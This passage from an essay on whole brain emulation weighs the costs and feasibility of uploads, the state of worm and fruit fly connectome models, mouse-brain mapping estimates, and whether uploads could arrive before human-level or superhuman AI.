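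Running uploads very slowly is another way to save money. Katja Grace's AI Impacts post *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (2015) explains Hanson's estimate of how slowly the slowest uploads would run. Halving an upload's speed halves the computing it needs but leaves its memory needs almost unchanged. Slowing down therefore saves money until memory becomes the main cost. Using AI Impacts' figures for the brain, Hanson put that point between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth.

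At the middle estimate, a thousand years would feel like three seconds, and an upload running since the Big Bang would have experienced about 16 months. Even at a millionth of human speed, a thousand years would feel like less than nine hours. "At these rates, immortality looks a lot like dying," Grace wrote. On the chips in the 2026 estimate, memory is the main cost even at normal speed, so slowing the mind would save money only if the owner also moved it to cheaper, slower storage.

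Wealthy uploads might live long enough for their minds to deteriorate. Hanson thought that after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, uploads might go mad or become unable to learn. The obvious remedy would be to restore a younger backup, but the upload would then lose all its memories since that backup.

### Whether the end of death would be a singularity

If uploads were conscious, were the same people as the originals, and lasted, their survival would carry some weight under Kurzweil's definition of the singularity, which includes death among the things that would change, and none under Anissimov's. But if ending death were enough to mark the singularity, a cure for ageing would count too.

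Aubrey de Grey, then chief science officer of the SENS Foundation, a charity that works on ageing, proposed repairing the damage that builds up in the body instead of trying to prevent it. He guessed that the first good repairs would give people in middle age about thirty more years. In that time, researchers would learn to repair some of the remaining damage, which would give them more time still. Once therapies improved quickly enough, patients could avoid the illnesses of old age indefinitely. A friend of his named this point the "Methuselarity", and de Grey compared it with the singularity in a talk he first gave at a conference on the singularity.

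De Grey thought the singularity would be more dramatic technically and the Methuselarity more dramatic for people. Machines would keep speeding up in a singularity, whereas the pace of medical progress needed to stay ahead of ageing would fall over time. With the Methuselarity, though, human lifespans, which had been rising slowly, would suddenly become indefinite. His forecast depends on therapies that don't yet exist, and the first thirty years are the hardest to believe.

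People cured of ageing could still die from accidents, murder and infection. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, they would live for a thousand years on average. Uploads with good backups could live longer. But a biological cure would avoid most of the doubts about consciousness and identity, because patients would keep their own brains. It could also produce some of the political effects that worried Karnofsky, since a dictator who never aged could hold power for centuries without being uploaded.

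Neither kind of survival would change economic growth much by itself. About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year. If all deaths stopped and births stayed the same, the world's population would grow by about 1.6 per cent a year instead of about 0.85 per cent. It grew faster than that in the 1960s. Retirement, inheritance and politics would change enormously over the following century, but research and output would not increase sharply, as they might if minds could be copied. If uploading would mark the singularity because it ends death, then so would a successful treatment for ageing, even without uploading.

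## Whether uploads or superhuman AI would come first

Hanson's copied workers would transform the economy only if nobody had already built AI that does the same work more cheaply. If uploads arrived after such AI, machines would already be multiplying and helping to design their successors, so uploads could hardly start an intelligence explosion or a new growth mode. Uploading would have the same value to the person scanned in either order, because no AI continues a particular human life. The claim that uploading causes the singularity therefore depends on uploads arriving before human-level AI.

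### What the worm and fly models leave out

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and scientists published a map of their connections in 1986, but nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of it. The best simulations crawl convincingly but can't learn. A major obstacle is recording the activity of the worm's neurons. According to Schons, the best recordings cover about half the neurons for a few minutes, and only if researchers immobilise the animal. When the worm crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and recordings capture less than a third of the neurons. Schons uses this to answer people who cite the worm as proof that emulation is hopeless, since a tiny animal can be harder to record than a large one. But it also means that methods developed on one species may need reinventing for the next.

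Fruit fly models have got further. In 2024 a Berkeley group, with Philip Shiu as first author, turned a map of about 140,000 neurons in a female fly's brain into a working model. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, the map supplied the pattern of connections and the number of contacts between each pair of cells. The group estimated each connection's strength from the number of contacts, used another program's prediction of which chemical each synapse releases, and assumed that every neuron had the same threshold and timing. When the group switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. The group then activated some of the same cells in living flies, and some of the model's predictions proved correct. That is a good result for such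 a crude model, though it concerns reflexes that take well under a minute.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats, next to a flickering picture of a fly's brain. Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

The company's technical account does not support the claim. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the team connected the Berkeley model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the software converts events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, into activity in the brain model's sensory neurons. It then runs the brain model and reads a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body and number more than 1,000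 in a real fly. Activity in these neurons makes the body go forward, turn, groom or feed, and the body's own software, which its makers trained to imitate real flies, computes the leg movements. The team set by hand how strongly each signal acts on the body. The visual activity that fills much of the picture of the brain has little effect on what the fly does.

The brain model only selects among movements that the simulated body can already make. A real fly coordinates its legs with about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, and Eon simulated none of them. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a blog post that checks the claim, suggests replacing the whole brain model with a short script that makes the fly groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The video would look much the same. Carboncopies, which wants brain emulation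 to succeed, made a similar objection.

Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington tested whether a virtual fly's walking is good evidence that its brain model is realistic. For *The digital sphinx* (2026), they attached a simulation of a worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body and trained a separate network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly was able to walk, but they concluded that a randomly wired brain would have done as well, because all the learning happened in the translating network. Reviewers for the journal eLife agreed that Eon's claim, which came without a paper or code, deserved the challenge, but pointed out that the team hadn't tried a random brain. One added that worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring may have helped. The experiment also differs from Eon's set-up, where a person chose the links between brain and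 body. It shows that lifelike walking is poor evidence for a lifelike brain, but not that Eon's brain model does nothing.

Shiu, who now leads engineering at Eon, told a neuroscience magazine for its article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly". He would have preferred to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Futurism reported that Eon's next goal is to emulate a mouse brain, and that it eventually hopes to emulate a human-scale one.

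In September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a better map, which covers the wiring of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord. It took a decade to produce and contains over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections (Leong, 2026, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*). Modellers can now try to follow a signal from the eye to the leg without relying on a controller trained by someone else. Within days, programmers had the simulated fly playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind these games and found that most of them did not run from sensation to movement through the fly's wiring. The fly that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned one track and couldn't play others.

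Mineault also gives a reason to doubt that success with flies would carry over to people. Fly brains vary little between individuals, and their wiring determines much of what they do. The mammalian cortex depends more on learning, which none of these models reproduces properly.

### Why learning is the hard part

An emulated person who forgot everything after a minute would be useless as an engineer and would hardly be living a life. Researchers therefore need to know the rules by which synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish over hours and days. To find those rules directly, they would have to watch the same synapses in a living brain for that long. The microscopes that can see individual synapses across a whole brain work only on dead tissue, so they can show each brain at only one moment.

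The 2026 LessWrong post on the price of emulations describes a slower way. Researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways, kill them at different moments and compare the results. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the true cost, because nobody has worked out the full rules for even one type of neuron.

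In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, published on his blog Soft Machines around 2014, the physicist Richard Jones argues that the difficulty affects the whole project. Engineers can emulate a phone's processor on another machine without simulating its electrons, because its circuits were designed to switch cleanly between two states and to ignore small differences between chips. Jones sees no reason why evolution would have given brains a similar separation between computation and physical detail. A brain's signals constantly rebuild the parts that carry them, through proteins that change shape in response to chemicals and voltages. Since a single protein can act as a logic gate, Jones takes the molecule to be the basic unit of the brain's computing. On that view, a true simulation would need molecular detail, which is beyond any computer he could foresee. He was confident that nobody alive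 when he wrote would be uploaded, but less sure whether anyone ever could be.

Jones rejects Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption of scale separation, and he seems to overstate his case. He objects that a map of a dead brain omits its electrical state. But surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake with their memories, so the lasting part of a mind must be stored in something more durable. The Berkeley fly model also predicted real responses even though it left out nearly all the chemistry.

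His argument is stronger for learning. Drugs, hormones, lost sleep and small genetic differences alter how people learn and feel, mostly without changing the wiring much. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might begin as a good likeness and drift away from the original over months, like somebody on a long course of a powerful drug. Modellers might be able to prevent this without simulating every molecule, by studying the molecules once and summarising their effects in short equations. Work on the worm and the fly hasn't yet shown whether such equations are good enough.

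### The missing mouse map

Researchers will want to emulate a mouse brain before risking a human one, but no complete map of a mouse brain exists yet. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging one would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Correcting the software's tracing mistakes by hand would then cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years.

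Schons thinks that three inventions have made this estimate obsolete. Expansion microscopy soaks tissue in a polymer that swells it to about twenty times its normal width, so that ordinary light microscopes can see synapses. E11 Bio, a non-profit, labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which makes neighbouring fibres easier to tell apart. Google's PATHFINDER software, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, cuts the human correction work by a factor of about 80. That alone would reduce Wellcome's figures for the cost of corrections to between $90 million and $260 million. In one part of his essay, Schons suggests that a whole mouse map would take about five years and $100 million, but in another he puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions. Public plans are slower. The American National Institutes of Health intend to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse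 brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

Recording the activity of a whole mouse brain is much further off. Microscopes can now record about a million neurons 20 times a second. Recording every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second would produce 700 times as much data, and doing the same for a human brain would produce about 860,000 times as much. Schons doesn't expect anyone to do this for mammals soon. He hopes modellers will learn to infer activity from the structure and chemistry of dead tissue, an approach he calls speculative.

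A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. According to the LessWrong post, today's electron microscopes would need around 190,000 microscope-years to scan a human brain. Faster light microscopes might do it in 16,000, if engineers could make them work at the necessary resolution. Finishing in a year would then take 16,000 microscopes, one or two thousand people to prepare the tissue, and around $4 billion.

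Schons's estimates for working emulations, which he calls optimistic, look like this:

| Brain | Neurons | Complete wiring map by late 2026 | First convincing emulation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or young zebrafish | Under a million | Yes, for the fly | In three to eight years | About $100 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | No | The 2030s, perhaps ten years later | About $1 billion, perhaps ten times more |
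| Human | 86 billion | No | The late 2040s, perhaps 20 to 50 years later | Tens of billions of dollars, perhaps ten times more |

Schons's estimates for mice and humans depend on emulation succeeding in small animals first. His range for a human brain extends to the end of this century. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and no more than 5,000 including related work in neuroscience, hardware and software. A field this small makes prediction harder, because a few retirements or one generous donor could change the schedule. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, an undated guide for newcomers to AI safety, gives Sandberg's median date for the technology as 2064, well inside Schons's range.

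Even in the late 2040s, the first human emulation might not satisfy anyone who hopes for uploading. Schons expects modellers to combine data from many brains, so the emulation would be generic and have no particular person's memories. The LessWrong post also interprets his target as a model with frozen connections, which could behave like a brain for a short time but couldn't learn. That may be a little unfair, because Schons says a proper emulation must include changes in wiring. But the computing estimates in his team's report leave out long-term learning, and nobody has shown how to add it.

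### How soon AI might get there

Forecasters now discuss human-level AI in terms of years. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed development by a lot. The group gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. It based this mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

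The group has long expected faster progress than most, and not everyone in the industry saw the same acceleration. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still steered or contributed to about 88 per cent of code changes. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

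The record of the past two years favours the faster forecasts of AI progress. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026) checked 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone had expected too little, with company leaders the main exception. In mathematics, djbinder's LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved between June and early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. No animal emulation has solved a problem that its modellers didn't set up for it.

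Even if the AI Futures Project's date for AI researchers were fifteen years too early, human-level AI would still arrive in the early 2040s, before Schons's optimistic date for a generic human emulation. For emulation to come first, AI would have to stall for decades at a barrier that neither more computing nor better algorithms could overcome, while neuroscience kept improving. Hanson assumed this in 1994. AI can already do so much of what people do that the barrier would have to lie among the abilities it still lacks, and copying a brain would have to get around it.

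### Copies without uploads

AI developers can already do the kind of copying that Hanson expected uploads to bring, without scanning a brain. Training a model is slow and expensive, but afterwards anyone with the files can run as many copies as their chips allow, and each copy starts with everything the training produced. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 copies of its Claude model, working as agents, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. According to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), a researcher linked to a Copenhagen team called it essentially the team's own unpublished finding.

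Uploads would have trouble competing with AI models for chips. The LessWrong post's central estimate is that one emulation needs 20,000 H100s, which could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. One forecast put the world's AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, which would be enough to run about 2,000 emulations. A two-thousand-word memo would cost a few cents from an AI model and well over $100,000 from an emulation that needed several hours to write it.

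Emulations would get cheaper. Developers might train a small neural network to imitate a large emulation. This would probably work for the next few seconds of behaviour, but less reliably for how a person's beliefs change over years. But AI would be getting cheaper too, and it doesn't have to simulate the parts of a brain that control digestion or balance. An emulated worker would keep an advantage only where the customer wanted a human mind, or one particular person's mind.

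AI copies have not produced the boom that Hanson forecast for uploads. Growth rates remain ordinary because AI still needs people for many tasks, and factories and power stations take time to build. Those constraints would limit uploads as well. But uploading looked like the cause of a new growth mode because it would make minds copyable, and AI now provides copyable minds without a brain scan.

People who hope to survive by being uploaded still have to wait for emulation, and for a version that keeps an individual's memories, which Schons treats as a further and more speculative step. Those who die before then would have to rely on biostasis to preserve whatever the scan will need. Whether the preservation works matters more to them than whether AI comes first.

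### If AI stopped, or if it helped

A long enough halt to AI development could let emulation overtake it. Some people who worry about AI would welcome that, as Chalmers would have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a much shorter wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. A bill from the American politicians Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, but it hasn't become law.

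If governments did stop AI in 2027, short of human level, the halt would have to last about twenty years to reach Schons's optimistic date, and with his error bars it could be forty to seventy. A halt with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have about a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty years. Money taken from AI would shorten the wait, since the emulation field receives only tens of millions of dollars a year. But the field couldn't spend a sudden billion well, because training people and equipping laboratories takes years.

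Emulation research might also undermine the halt. Partial understanding of the brain wouldn't be enough to create an upload, but it could give engineers new techniques for building AI. The size of this risk depends on how much biology can still contribute to AI. Neuroscience seems to have contributed very little in the past five years, and the LessWrong post estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. The risk would be greater if AI progress had stalled for lack of an idea that brains already use.

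A halt would have better prospects if it came later, once AI could do research as well as people but before it far surpassed them. Human-level AI could trace neurons, design experiments and write simulations, so emulation might take only about a year. A halt with the same 5 per cent annual chance of collapse would probably last that long. Uploads would still come after AGI but could precede superintelligence.

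Unless AI development is halted, AI would speed up work on emulation but would probably become superhuman before emulation was finished. Schons doubts that AI would help as much as its enthusiasts expect, because emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of which require handling tissue. The LessWrong post assumes that AI removes every obstacle except the physical ones, but still estimates that working out the rules of learning would take 3 to 12 months, because neurons grown in a dish need time to mature. Testing the method on mice would take 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain another 2 to 4. Done one after another, these steps would take 7 to 20 months. The post allows for about six months if nearly everything works the first time and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment. A year or more is more likely, because scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later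 discovered it had missed an essential molecule could not scan the same brain again.

A superintelligence might find a quicker way to scan a brain. The author doubts it, because a person's wiring amounts to petabytes of information, held in details about 15 nanometres across and spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres. Microscopes that can pick out single cells in a living brain see only about a millimetre deep. X-ray methods can image preserved tissue without slicing it, but so far only in pieces a few hundredths of a millimetre wide. Kurzweil proposes tiny robots that read the brain from inside, but Jones thinks they would be far harder to build than their supporters suppose. All of these judgements are human guesses about what a much greater mind couldn't do, which is the kind of prediction Vinge distrusted. But even if a superintelligence found a way to scan a brain in a day, superhuman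 AI would still have come before the upload it made possible.
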